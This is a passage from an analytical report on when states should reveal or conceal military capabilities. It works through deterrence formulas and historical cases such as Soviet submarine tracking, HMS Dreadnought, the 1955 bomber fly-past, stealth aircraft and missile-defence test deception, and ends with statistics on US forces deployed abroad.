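The formula accounts for responsiveness through T and uniqueness through W. If the state has other weapons that could do most of what this one does, it might lose only 20 in a war from not having this one, and the expected loss would be 4.

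| | Rival needs ten years | Rival needs one year |
|---|---|---|
| Unique capability (W = 100) | Gain 50, loss 20: reveal | Gain 5, loss 20: conceal |
| One of several (W = 20) | Gain 50, loss 4: reveal | Gain 5, loss 4: reveal, just |

The last result is sensitive to the value of d. If d were 3 instead of 5, the state would gain 3 and lose 4, so it should keep the capability secret. A government is unlikely to know any of these numbers to within a factor of two. T is especially hard to estimate because it depends on the rival's engineers, budget and bureaucracy.

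The formula also assumes that the secret would otherwise have lasted. Suppose there is an even chance that a spy or the rival's routine modernisation would have ended it before any war. The expected loss from revealing a unique capability then falls from 20 to 10, and the break-even point falls from four years to two. A state should therefore be more willing to reveal a secret it expects to lose soon.

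The gain can outlast T. If the rival signs a border treaty in the first year because of the capability, the treaty may survive the countermeasure. Long calls this locking in the political gain. In the illustration, a ten-year settlement would be worth 50 even if the capability stopped working after one year. But a settlement that rests only on the rival's temporary weakness may not last that long.

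### Hunting Soviet missile submarines

Green and Long test their argument on the American effort to find Soviet ballistic missile submarines. Like the American Polaris submarines, the Soviet ones were meant to survive a first strike, but their survival was uncertain if the enemy could follow them.

In the 1960s Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to cross an ocean to threaten most of the United States. According to a Soviet-side account excerpted in the IUSS-CAESAR Alumni Association's *Open Source Document That Discusses Soviet Knowledge of SOSUS*, a Yankee-class submarine took 11 to 13 days to reach its Atlantic patrol area. On the way it had to pass through the gaps between Norway and Bear Island and between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The submarines were most vulnerable to detection during this crossing. The United States tracked them with great success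 and kept its methods secret.

Both of Green and Long's variables favoured secrecy at this stage. Long told International Security that American officials believed tracking gave them very good warning of Soviet preparations for a major war, and that they had few other sources of such warning. They also thought the Soviets could fix their vulnerability to tracking fairly easily, and might do so over time even without learning how exposed they were.

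John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, then sold the secret to the Soviet Union. The public learned nothing, and the US government took some time to work out what had happened. According to Long, the Soviets overhauled their submarine programme in response, building missiles with much longer ranges and keeping the submarines closer to home, where Soviet ships and aircraft could protect them. The United States needed years to recover part of its ability to find them.

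From roughly the 1980s, American officials spoke much more openly. US Navy chiefs described the regained capability in testimony to Congress. According to the Submarine Force Museum, the first official statement of the strategy probably came in 1985, when Navy Secretary John Lehman said that American submarines would attack Soviet missile submarines. Washington had become more confident that the Soviets could not easily make their submarines quiet, even if they learned a lot about American methods. One former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American military and industrial strength that was too high to climb.

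The theory correctly predicts secrecy in the 1960s and openness in the 1980s. But the earlier period is weak evidence for it, because older theories also predict that states will hide such capabilities. Its distinctive prediction concerns the 1980s, and the change then has other possible explanations. One is that much of the older secret was already gone, as Walker's arrest in 1985 confirmed. Another is that officials testify to Congress partly to get money. Lewis (1989), in *Getting More Deterrence out of Deliberate Capability Revelation*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, mentions two secret drone programmes whose purposes allegedly became public partly through defence politics. The former policymaker's account supports Green and Long because it identifies Moscow as the intended audience, but a single remark does not rule out Congress as a second audience.

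The United States never entirely hid its intentions either. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (Center for Naval Analyses, 1986) concludes that official statements since 1970 would have led a reasonable analyst to expect American attacks on Soviet ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs). This makes the contrast between a silent period and an open one less sharp, but the contrast remains, because a navy can admit that it would like to sink certain submarines without revealing that it knows where they are. By the 1980s the intention was explicit. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes a strategy that targeted the submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war.

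The Soviet response may also owe less to Walker than Long's account suggests. The first Delta-class submarine, which could fire at the United States from waters near home, entered service in 1972. Walker began spying only in the late 1960s, and a new long-range missile takes many years to develop, so the Soviets had probably decided to build it before his information could influence them. A U.S. Naval Institute (1985) article gives two likely reasons for the new submarine types and deployments: the changing American nuclear threat and Western success in hunting submarines. The Soviets could have noticed that success without knowing exactly how the West achieved it. Walker's information may have affected how they used the new submarines more than whether they built them.

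Historians also differ over how hard the Soviets found it to build quiet submarines. Long presents their difficulty as the reason the United States could risk revealing its capability. The foreword to Cote's history of submarine warfare says instead that truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines appeared in the mid-1980s and posed a decisive challenge to the US Navy. The two accounts may partly concern different classes of submarine. American officials may also have been too confident that the Soviets would struggle. That mistake would still fit the theory, which explains a state's decisions by the response it *expects*, but it would make the decision to reveal look less wise.

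Long thinks the later revelations were fairly effective in shaping the competition. Secrecy had kept outsiders from understanding what the United States could do. Long and Green argued in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) that analysts had greatly overrated the safety of nuclear missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, because American efforts to track them had succeeded more than most people realised.

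The Walker affair also shows that a state can be wrong about whether it still has a secret. Before American intelligence learned in the late 1970s how far the Soviets had revised their naval plans, the US Navy expected to win a war at sea easily. An official quoted by the Submarine Force Museum said the Americans then had to rewrite their own war plan. A government that wrongly believes its secret is intact does not try to gain politically from what the rival already knows, and it keeps counting on a wartime advantage that may have disappeared.

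### Showing the effect and hiding the method

A state can sometimes reveal part of a capability and keep the rest secret. In *Article Review 145*, a generally favourable review of the Green and Long article, Holmes (2020) objects that the article uses "capability" loosely for weapons and other hardware, not for what they make possible. A navy could show that it can hit ships at several hundred miles and still hide the technical details of the missile, its sensors and its fire control. Rivals would then have reason to fear the missile without learning how to stop it.

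Green and Long's earlier essay similarly recommended deception that shows a weapon's effects but conceals how it works. They believe the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* also treats how and when to reveal a capability as decisions in their own right, and its cases include stealth aircraft and missile defence experiments. Partial disclosure lengthens T in the formula. But a rival that knows only that something is possible can still direct its research towards it, and a rival that sees only the effect may think it was faked.

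Holmes also points out that secrecy can make a weapon less effective. If crews never practise with it under realistic conditions, it may perform badly or fail completely when they first need it. Green and Long describe a related problem in American war games. Many players lack clearance for the most secret programmes, so the organisers ask them to trust that the capabilities exist and will work. One participant called these capabilities "magic pixie dust". Commanders who know so little about a weapon are unlikely to plan well for its use, so secrecy may protect less wartime value than it appears to.

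A government may need to show more than it would like if the appearance of its weapons gives a false impression of their quality. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who wrote that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck and looked formidable, while American ships stored more advanced missiles inside the hull and looked dull. Observers who could not judge the electronics might therefore have misjudged which navy was stronger. Holmes sees a similar problem today with Chinese destroyers, which resemble American ones but whose quality outsiders cannot easily check in peacetime.

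A public display aimed at one rival also reaches every other government, and some may respond faster than the intended audience. Allison and Herzog (2020) discussed the spread of technology in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks*, part of an exchange with Green and Long. In the illustration, revealing the capability is worthwhile when the rival needs ten years to find a countermeasure. But if the same display helps a third state copy the capability within two years, the resulting loss must be subtracted from the net gain, and a loss above 30 would wipe it out.

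Green and Long's framework can account for this if responsiveness includes copying as well as countering, by everyone who will see the display. The practical answer may be to tell one rival privately. Walker's betrayal had this effect by accident, since the Soviets learned about American tracking but the public did not. But a private message does little to reassure allies, and the rival can pass it on.

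Holmes also wanted Green and Long to apply the theory to present-day submarines. The question has become more pressing because the United States, China and Russia all keep a significant share of their long-range nuclear weapons at sea (Stefanick 2025). Applying the theory would require estimating how quickly Chinese designers could correct a weakness that the United States revealed. Soviet shipbuilding in the 1980s would be a poor guide because China's industry is much larger and more modern.

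### Revealing in a crisis

Green and Long doubt that revealing a secret capability in a crisis is usually worthwhile. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu (2024), in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), identify three situations in which it could be. They build a formal model of a crisis between an aggressor and a defender that are already long-term competitors. Each regards the other's gain as its own loss. Neither knows exactly what weapons the other has or how willing it is to fight, and each revises its estimates when it sees new evidence. Both would rather avoid war if they can get what they want without it.

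In the model, a state may reveal a weapon as a *substitute* for more direct military pressure. This requires a large gap in power that the weaker side has not noticed. The stronger side shows a new weapon instead of sending a fleet, and the weaker side corrects its estimate of the gap and backs down. Jensen and colleagues imagine China doing this to the Philippines during a confrontation in the South China Sea. The display fails if the weaker side does not notice or understand it, so the stronger side has to accompany it with diplomacy and other messages.

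A state may also reveal a secret capability to *reduce risk* when the two sides are about equally strong. In this case the challenger is gambling, perhaps because its leader faces economic decline or trouble at home and expects to lose badly by doing nothing. Jensen and colleagues draw on prospect theory, which holds that people who see themselves as losing take larger risks. The defender shows a hidden weapon to make the challenger reconsider the odds and to gain time for negotiation.

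This argument seems the weakest of the three. A leader who gambles because inaction looks disastrous may understand the odds well. To deter that leader, a new weapon would have to make war look worse than the leader's troubles at home, or the defender would have to offer a way out that made inaction less painful. Jensen and colleagues recognise that the defender would need very good intelligence about the other leadership.

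Finally, a state may reveal a capability to *compensate* for weakness exposed in another war. Russia's poor performance in Ukraine has led Western governments to lower their estimates of its forces, so Jensen and colleagues expect Moscow to show new weapons more often than Washington. The same reasoning can also lead a state to keep a weapon secret. If China already thinks less of American forces because Russia has jammed Western missiles in Ukraine, China has less need to reveal a weapon to discourage American intervention. A state whose reputation is falling also has a reason to exaggerate, so its rivals should discount anything short of a costly signal.

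The model builds on the idea that states fight partly because they misjudge each other's strength. It deals less with how information moves inside a government, where Lewis expected most crisis revelations to fail. In 1982 the Air Force's director of plans first asked whether revealing hidden capabilities could strengthen deterrence, particularly in a crisis. Lewis, answering that question, thought a suitable capability would have to be shocking, believable and comprehensible to the rival's top leaders. Technical revelations mainly impress specialists on intelligence and operational staffs, and their importance may be distorted or diluted by the time the news reaches the leaders who decide. States also usually get into crises for political reasons that a new weapon does not remove. Even if the crisis ends, the competition continues and the rival works on a countermeasure. Lewis concluded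 that a major revelation in a crisis would seldom, if ever, gain a state more than it lost.

The CSIS model identifies conditions under which revealing a capability is rational, and Lewis doubts that a government will often meet them, so the two positions conflict less than they appear to. The illustrative formula also exaggerates the immediate loss from revealing. It counts the wartime advantage as lost as soon as war comes, but a rival that needs ten years to find a countermeasure cannot find one during a crisis that lasts a month. If war breaks out anyway, the capability still works, and the state loses its advantage later, in the next crisis. Revealing a capability could therefore make sense to prevent an imminent and terrible war, even without a lasting settlement, but it would rarely make sense in a minor dispute that the rival can reopen.

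Lewis was somewhat more hopeful about occasional revelations in peacetime. He thought these would not persuade the Soviets that they were weaker overall, but a few surprises might make Soviet planners worry about what else they had missed, and make Soviet leaders trust those planners less. This kind of deterrence depends on the rival's general doubt and can survive the loss of any one capability. Lewis also warned that a regular programme of surprises could become predictable, give away too much, or convince the rival that every revelation was a trick.

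Some American space commanders have made a similar argument for openness. SpaceNews reported General Nina Armagno's view that the US Space Force had to show rivals its capabilities to deter them. By then, the force had disclosed several systems, including an upgraded jammer for satellite communications. A jammer is relatively easy to disclose because other countries also have them, and knowing that one exists does not reveal how to resist it.

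### Why cyber capabilities are hard to display

Many cyber capabilities depend on a flaw in a rival's software, which the rival may be able to fix with a few changed lines of code and an update. T can therefore be weeks or even days, compared with years for a noisy submarine. With d still at 5 a year, revealing a capability that lasts one month after disclosure gains the state about 0.4. Even if the state has good substitutes and the expected loss is only 4, that loss is about ten times the gain.

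On this view, cyber capabilities are poor deterrents. A rival has little reason to believe in a secret weapon unless the state describes the flaw it exploits, and a convincing description helps the rival repair that flaw. The rival also cannot know whether a capability that worked last month still works, since a routine update may have removed the flaw by accident, and the attacker may be unsure too. Because either side could make the capability useless without noticing, it is hard to base a firm threat on it.

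One reply is that repairs take longer in practice than in theory. Organisations delay updates and may be reluctant to interrupt old equipment that runs a factory or a power grid. Long himself told International Security only that such repairs may be easy, and he contrasted them with weaknesses that require physical changes. A threat to equipment that a rival would have to replace piece by piece could remain credible for years. But a government facing a serious threat will hurry, and it will repair its most important systems first.

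A state that knows of many flaws can reveal one and still have others to use, and revealing it may convince the rival that more exist. The rival would then be deterred by the state's proven skill at finding flaws, which an update cannot remove. This is close to Lewis's argument about general doubt, and it is probably the strongest case for cyber deterrence. But the rival, once alarmed, may search for similar flaws and repair several at once. It may also become more cautious in general and still not believe a specific threat, because past break-ins don't show whether the state can stop a particular invasion force next week.

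Showing the effect while hiding the method could also help, though this is harder than with a missile at sea. Green and Long discuss alleged American efforts to make North Korean missiles fail through cyber and electronic means. If a test fails and North Korean engineers blame a faulty part, the failure deters nobody from attacking. If Washington claims responsibility, the engineers know to look for interference and may find the weakness. The failure deters North Korea only if it believes the United States was responsible but cannot discover how. That is possible, especially for a short time, but Washington could not count on it.

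These replies make cyber capabilities more useful for creating uncertainty than for backing a precise threat. The capabilities may still be very valuable in a war, which is a reason to keep the best ones hidden. AI systems that speed up finding and fixing flaws could shorten T further while making replacements easier to find.

A government that keeps a software flaw secret can leave its own citizens vulnerable, because they often use the same software as its rivals. ITPro's *The cyber secrets that are too good to reveal* quotes the head of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as saying that the CIA made everyone less safe by keeping flaws to itself instead of getting them fixed. If a government told the software's maker about the flaw, it would lose the weapon but protect its citizens better. It probably wouldn't deter its rivals, since they would see only another routine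 update.

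## Does a display make the rival give up, copy or build a counter?

A rival that sees a powerful new weapon may decide it cannot compete and give up, or it may match the weapon or neutralise it. Most governments that display a weapon would like the rival to give up. Some would also be happy to see it build an expensive countermeasure, because that would leave it less to spend on other things.

### Why copying works differently for missiles and battleships

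Suppose two states each keep 100 nuclear missiles at sea, and a surprise attack by either could destroy 90 of the other's. Each of the surviving ten could destroy a city. Building another 100 missiles would make a state no safer from its rival's surviving ten. If only one state had missiles at first and the other then copied them, the copying state would still have a strong reason not to attack, and the first state would now have the same reason.

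This holds only if neither side can disarm the other. If a surprise attack could destroy all 100 of a side's missiles, the attacker would escape retaliation, and each side would have to fear that the other was about to strike. Copying can create this danger. Suppose each side kept its 100 missiles in known silos on land, and each missile carried three warheads accurate enough to destroy a silo. One side could then attack all 100 enemy silos with 34 of its own missiles. Such missiles could neutralise the rival's force as well as match it, which missiles able to hit only cities could not do.

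Battleships mainly existed to fight other battleships, so their value depended on how many the enemy had. If a navy with 20 battleships and a rival with 10 both double their fleets, the odds in a battle stay roughly the same, but both governments have paid for twice as many ships. The weaker navy also cannot count on a few surviving ships to do unbearable harm, the way a state with ten surviving nuclear missiles can.

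### HMS *Dreadnought*

The Royal Navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906. The ship carried ten 12-inch guns, could reach 21 knots and made every earlier battleship obsolete, including Britain's own. Sandhaus argues in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this eliminated Britain's advantage and gave Germany an opportunity. Abbatiello notes that critics have long blamed Admiral John Fisher, then head of the navy, for wiping out Britain's lead in older ships. But Japan and the United States were already working on similar designs, so Britain would probably have lost much of that lead anyway.

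Germany copied the new type quickly. It laid down the first ships of its *Nassau* class in 1907, according to the online history *HMS Dreadnought*. In the same year it began widening the Kiel Canal so that larger ships could pass between the Baltic and the North Sea. The *Nassau* entered service in October 1909, almost three years after the *Dreadnought*, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website. The four ships of the class displaced 18,900 tons each and replaced battleships of 7,600 tons.

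Germany had decided to build a large fleet well before the *Dreadnought* appeared. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) traces the programme to navy laws of 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed it, wanted two German capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for every three British ones. He thought such a fleet would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and that this would press Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power. A 1906 law fitted the new ship types into the existing programme at three a year, and a 1908 law raised the rate to four for four years.

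The *Dreadnought* affected the kind of ship Germany built more clearly than it affected Germany's decision to compete. In 1906, British planners were still more concerned with France, Russia and new technology than with Germany. The case is therefore a good example of a rival copying a display, but a poor test of whether displays deter.

Tirpitz's fleet was much closer to a deliberate threat, and Britain responded by building more ships. After a public scare in 1909 over German shipbuilding, it ordered a massive construction programme, and the government accepted a constitutional crisis to raise new taxes. By the outbreak of war in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts in service or under construction and Germany had 26. Abbatiello gives lower totals of 29 and 17. On the first count, Germany was only four ships short of the 30 it needed to reach Tirpitz's target of two-thirds of the British fleet,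 but it could not close the gap because Britain could raise money more easily and was determined to stay ahead.

According to 1914-1918-online, clear-headed observers in Britain and Germany saw early on that Germany had lost the naval race, but Germany kept building. Tirpitz could block any arms agreement, and shipbuilders, political parties and newspapers in both countries had reasons to support a large navy. Talks in Berlin in February 1912 failed. Public displays of power, such as fleet reviews and ship launches, increased the hostility between the two countries. The race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, but the distrust it created left less room for diplomacy. A government may thus keep competing long after its own experts conclude that it cannot win, especially if the people running the programme are the ones who would have to admit defeat.

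### The bomber fly-past of 1955

In 1953 an American military attaché spotted a new Soviet long-range jet bomber, later known in the West as the Bison, at an airfield near Moscow. The Soviets showed it to the public on May Day 1954. An official history, CIA (1992), records that photographs of the bomber had an enormous impact on American intelligence experts, who were surprised that Soviet designers could build such a plane without copying a Western one. Yet CIA's *May Day Parade* shows that only one heavy jet bomber flew past.

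At an air show in July 1955, the Soviets made their small bomber fleet look much larger. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), the same ten bombers flew over the reviewing stand six times. In another common version, ten Bisons flew past, turned round out of sight and returned with eight more. Anyone who took each pass for new aircraft would have counted 60 bombers instead of ten in the first version, or 28 instead of 18 in the second.

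A weak air force could stage such a fly-past almost as cheaply as a strong one, so it was not a costly signal. But American analysts had few ways to check what it showed. In August 1953 a CIA official told an Air Force panel that the best intelligence on the Soviet interior was still German photography from the Second World War, which covered only the area west of the Urals. Analysts extrapolated Soviet production from what they had seen, and the US Air Force eventually claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100 Bisons.

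The fly-past and the supposed "bomber gap" gave supporters of a larger American bomber fleet a much better argument, but they had wanted more bombers for years. In 1948 a presidential commission had called for 120 more than President Truman thought advisable. The fly-past therefore cannot fully explain why the fleet eventually exceeded 2,500 aircraft.

The United States exposed the bluff with the U-2, a spy plane that flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach. Between 20 June and 10 July 1956, U-2s made eight flights beyond the Iron Curtain, five of them over the Soviet Union. CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap* reports that they photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons. Based on this evidence, the White House refused Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers. Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* cautions that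 the absence of Bisons from these bases alone did not settle whether the Soviets were producing them. CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957) counted ten Bisons over Moscow the following May.

The argument continued in Washington because the U-2 was secret. When the CIA gave Congress lower estimates in November 1956, it could not say where they came from. Some members suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get money, or that the White House had reduced the new ones to save money. The bluff therefore still had some influence on American politics after the government had seen through it.

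Soviet leaders may have hoped that the fly-past would discourage an attack while they were weak. No attack came, but there is little reason to think one would have come without the fly-past. Its visible effect was to encourage the rival to build.

### Disclosure as a way to make a rival spend

The fly-past made the United States worry about a gap that did not exist. Mahnken recommends that governments consider provoking such reactions on purpose, and compares three ways for a state to develop and reveal a capability. A *standard programme* is public from the start, with only some technical details hidden. A *classified programme* hides the capability, or its important features, to delay the rival's response. The third, which he calls *selective disclosure* in a narrower sense, reveals the capability to provoke a response.

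He records up to five dates for each weapon: when the programme starts, when the public learns of it, when forces receive the weapon, when they first use it in combat, and when a rival learns in detail how it works. His histories of the B-1 bomber and the F-117 attack aircraft show how much the timing can vary.

| Milestone | B-1, a standard programme | F-117, a classified programme |
|---|---|---|
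| Start | 1960s | November 1978 |
| Public unveiling | From the start | November 1988 |
| Deployment | October 1986 | October 1983 |
| First combat | 1998 | 1989 |
| Compromise | No date given | 1999, after Serbian forces shot one down |

A rival usually needs detailed information about a weapon to build an effective countermeasure, so Mahnken expects its decisive response to come after the weapon is deployed, and most likely after it has been used in combat or compromised. A demonstration can change this timing by making a weapon look closer to deployment than it is. The rival may then start work on a countermeasure too early, or try to counter a weapon that will never enter service.

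Mahnken would decide whether to reveal a capability by asking how much the rival cares about it, how the rival's bureaucracy would react, how quickly and cheaply the rival could counter it, and how easily the revealing state could take the next step. His question about speed is similar to Green and Long's concept of responsiveness. But Green and Long value a slow, expensive countermeasure mainly because it makes disclosure safer, while Mahnken thinks a state can reveal a capability in order to make the rival spend money on countering it.

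The United States developed the B-1 bomber openly and designed it to fly very low, where radar-guided defences would have less time to react. American planners expected the Soviets to respond because the Soviets had always spent heavily on air defence. Even after long-range missiles arrived, it took about 15 per cent of their military budget, roughly as much as the navy. The B-1 gave the Soviets a reason to buy interceptors that could find and shoot at aircraft flying below them, which they did field. They also built the Tu-160, a similar-looking bomber whose development the B-1 influenced.

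It is difficult to say how much of this the B-1 caused. The Soviets were spending on air defence long before it, and they needed better low-altitude defences anyway because American B-52s and cruise missiles also flew low. In 1987 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that America's ability to penetrate Soviet airspace had forced Moscow to invest the equivalent of more than $120 billion in air defence. His figure covered far more than the B-1, and he gave it in a report to Congress, which paid for the bombers.

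The F-117 and B-2 both used stealth, a set of techniques that make an aircraft hard to detect, especially by radar. Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced the technology in August 1980, but the Pentagon kept the F-117 secret until 10 November 1988. It put the B-2 bomber on public display 12 days later. Mahnken's War on the Rocks article describes the two unveilings as part of a decades-long effort to impose costs on the Soviet Union.

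The timing supports this only weakly. Mahnken reports that after the F-117's deployment, the Soviet military increased its air defence budget by 8 per cent a year, which would add almost half to the budget in five years. But the deployment was secret and took place in 1983, five years before the unveiling, so the unveiling cannot have started the increase. Brown's announcement, press reports that had begun in 1975, Soviet spying, or the B-1 and cruise missiles may have contributed. If air defence still took 15 per cent of military spending, the first year's rise would have cost only about 1.2 per cent of the whole military budget. Mahnken gives no separate figure for the Soviet response to the B-2, which first flew in July 1989, less than two and a half years before the Soviet Union broke up.

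Domestic politics also influenced what the United States revealed. Brown made his announcement during an election campaign, partly to deflect criticism of the Carter administration for cancelling the B-1. The programme would also soon need budgets too large to hide. The Reagan administration had accused Carter of playing politics with the secret, so it waited until just after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. In 1986 the Air Force had nearly used the aircraft against Libya, but Weinberger was reluctant to reveal it. The government evidently valued concealment for most of the decade, even though secrecy added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the cost of the B-2.

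There is better evidence that the Soviets would have struggled to neutralise stealth. American intelligence estimated in 1985 that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to it for at least ten years. This made stealth fairly safe to reveal and gave Soviet planners good reason to doubt their defences, but it is not evidence that the disclosure led them to waste money.

**The XB-70** was a high-altitude, high-speed bomber that the United States developed but never deployed. Mahnken writes that the Soviets launched two very expensive programmes, the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 anti-aircraft missile, in response to the XB-70 and other fast, high-flying American aircraft. The United States then chose low-flying bombers, which the MiG-25 and SA-5 were poorly suited to stopping.

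Of Mahnken's cases, the XB-70 has the clearest link between an American programme and a Soviet countermeasure, because the Soviet weapons suited that particular threat. Mahnken classes it as a "dead end", a demonstration meant to draw a rival into unproductive work. But the United States had wanted the XB-70 as a real bomber, and nothing in his account shows that American officials planned to draw the Soviets into such work. Not all the Soviet money was wasted, because the Soviets were also responding to the A-12 spy plane, which did enter service. The case shows that a rival can spend heavily on the wrong countermeasure, but not that a government can reliably make this happen.

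In the Homing Overlay Experiment of 1983 and 1984, the US Army tested whether an interceptor could destroy a missile warhead by colliding with it. It launched targets from California and interceptors from the Pacific. The first three interceptors missed, and the Army reported that the fourth hit its target in June 1984.

Some of this was planned deception. The Pentagon intended to make near misses look like hits to influence Soviet views of American missile defence. Mahnken describes a plan to blow up the target if an interceptor came close, and says the aim grew to include making the Soviets spend money on defences and countermeasures. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says* reported that scientists who had worked on the project alleged in 1993 that the fourth test was rigged.

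*Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, found that the deception plan covered the first two tests but did not affect their results, and that the Pentagon dropped it before the third. Mahnken's account instead suggests that the plan was in place for all three failed tests. GAO concluded that the interceptor did hit the target in the fourth test, and that the collision destroyed the target without help from an explosive charge. But the Pentagon had made the target easier for the interceptor's infrared sensor to find, and did not tell Congress. The Soviets therefore saw a real hit under favourable conditions.

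Mahnken's evidence concerns the whole Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defence programme that President Reagan announced in March 1983, and he ties no Soviet programme or spending to the test itself. He cites a Soviet ambassador who recalled that Moscow's leaders treated Reagan's announcement as a real threat, and others who remembered fearing an expensive competition. But Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, examined official Soviet documents and found that SDI was not decisive in advancing arms control, despite serious Soviet concern. Podvig (2013) had written that SDI seriously complicated arms control, and that the Soviet military, defence industry and political leaders never held a single view of it. Such documents are especially useful because writing on SDI had relied almost entirely on American sources, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic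 Offense Initiative*.

### When the rival's spending is not a success

Mahnken suggests measuring the value of a revelation by the costs it imposes on a competitor or by the deterrence it adds. These measures can move in opposite directions. A defender might welcome the expense of a rival's countermeasure, but in this report's first calculation the countermeasure made attack worthwhile again.

Drawing the rival into a dead end may not avoid this problem. A countermeasure to a weapon that never enters service does not improve the rival's real chance of winning, but its leaders may not know that, and they may feel much safer than they are if they have just paid for expensive new interceptors. If they wrongly believe the countermeasure has restored their chances, they will attack just as readily as if they were right.

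Much also depends on how the rival pays for its response. American strategists hoped that Moscow would fund air defence by cutting its offensive forces, which would have made the United States safer. If Moscow raised total military spending instead, Soviet citizens would bear the cost and the threat to the United States would stay the same. If it copied the American weapon, the threat would grow, because the Tu-160 bomber, unlike an anti-aircraft missile near Moscow, could attack the United States.

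The relative size of the two economies also matters. Suppose a display costs a state 10 and leads its rival to spend 8. If their economies are worth 200 and 50, the state has spent 5 per cent of its income and the rival 16 per cent, so the state may still come out ahead. If the economies were the same size, the state would come out behind because it spent more than its rival. Mahnken argues that the United States could afford some unfavourable exchanges with the much smaller Soviet economy, but that it needs each exchange with China to cost China more than it costs the United States, perhaps a great deal more.

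The fly-past of 1955 took only a few hours of flying and helped persuade the United States to spend heavily on bombers. The Soviet Union would have built air defences anyway, but the larger American fleet gave it more to defend against. Mahnken credits American bombers with keeping Soviet air defence spending high, which he counts as an American success. The bluff may therefore have increased Soviet spending as well.

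A bluff can also fail later, when the rival discovers it. The Pentagon gave up its missile defence deception partly because exposure would have damaged the Soviet belief in American technological superiority. That would have made genuine displays less convincing too.

Some of Mahnken's suggestions could make a crisis more dangerous. He suggests the United States might benefit if rivals worried about the safety of their nuclear forces and moved money from conventional forces into protecting them. If a rival spends the money on hiding its missiles better, both sides remain deterred and the rival has less to spend on tanks and ships. But the display works by making the rival doubt that enough of its missiles would survive an attack. Until they are better protected, the rival may build more missiles or prepare to launch them at the first warning, which would make a false alarm more likely to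 start a war.

Mahnken's Soviet cases include no attack or other act that Moscow planned and then abandoned because of the display. Years of extra spending can still weaken a rival and make its leaders more cautious, but a poorer rival may also decide to act before it falls further behind. According to 1914-1918-online, losing the naval race added to German elites' panic about their country's future as a world power, which helped make them willing to risk war in July 1914.

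## What do statistics, surveys and experiments show about shows of force?

Researchers can compare many countries and years to find out whether attacks are rarer where a state has shown or stationed forces, since no one can tell from a single case what a rival would have done without seeing the display. The comparison is difficult because governments tend to send forces to places they already consider dangerous.

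### American forces stationed abroad

One of the most detailed comparisons is a RAND report, *Understanding the Deterrent Impact of U.S. Overseas Forces*, by Frederick, Watts and colleagues (2020). They compiled yearly records of American forces overseas since 1946, separating heavy ground forces, such as armoured and artillery units, from light infantry, air defence units, fighters, bombers and carrier groups. They combined these records with a standard list of militarised disputes between states, which runs to 2010. They classed threats and displays of force as low-intensity disputes, and uses of force and wars as high-intensity ones.

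Frederick and colleagues estimated the chance that one state would start a dispute with another in a given year, for every pair of states that might realistically fight. They used the American forces present a year earlier, gave less weight to distant forces and left out forces already in combat. They also estimated how likely the United States was to send troops to each country and adjusted for it. Otherwise, troops sent in response to a danger would seem to have caused it.

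Heavy ground forces stationed near a threatened state, but not inside it, had the clearest association with peace. In any one year, the chance that a given state would start a high-intensity dispute with a given target was about 3 per cent, compared with roughly 1.5 per cent when about 100,000 heavy troops were nearby. That is a small gain for so many soldiers, although the same army can protect several countries at once.

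By contrast, allies that hosted light ground forces faced more disputes, mostly minor ones. But almost all of this result comes from Japan, which has hosted many light American troops since 1945 and has been a frequent target of North Korea and of the Soviet Union, later Russia. The troops may have provoked some of those disputes, or Japan's neighbours might have started them anyway. Allies that hosted heavy forces faced fewer serious disputes, but that result depends largely on Cold War West Germany, which the United States had many other reasons to defend.

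Frederick and colleagues found no clear effect from carrier groups. Fighter aircraft stationed nearby were associated with fewer minor disputes but a greater number of serious ones short of war, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. Ships and aircraft are hard to study this way because they may have moved by the time a dispute begins. Heavy ground forces are slow and expensive to move, which may make them a more convincing commitment. They are also more capable in battle than light infantry, and the statistics do not show which advantage impresses a rival.

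### Forces sent during a crisis

Frederick and colleagues also examined 259 crises between states from 1946 to 2015. In 21 of them, the United States sent extra forces to support the threatened state before any major fighting. Some of the 21 appear in more than one row below because the United States sent more than one kind of force.

| Forces sent | Crises | Escalated to major clashes or war | Threatened state satisfied with the outcome |
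|---|---|---|---|
| Naval | 17 | 6 | 12 |
| Land-based air | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Ground combat | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| All crises, with or without American forces | 259 | 166 | 169 |

About 64 per cent of all the crises escalated, compared with a third of those in which the United States sent forces. (The report's summary gives the second figure as "little more than one-quarter", but its list shows seven escalations in 21 crises.) The difference is statistically significant for ships, aircraft and ground troops alike, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce it.

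None of the four crises with ground troops escalated, but that record is less impressive than it looks because two of the four, the Berlin crises of 1958 and 1961, were rounds of one dispute. The chance that four crises picked at random from the 259 would all have avoided escalation is about 1.6 per cent. Treating the Berlin crises as one case raises that chance to about 4.5 per cent. The naval record also looks weaker if one counts only full-scale wars. Two of the 17 crises with American naval deployments became wars, as did 29 of the 242 without them, or about 12 per cent of each group.

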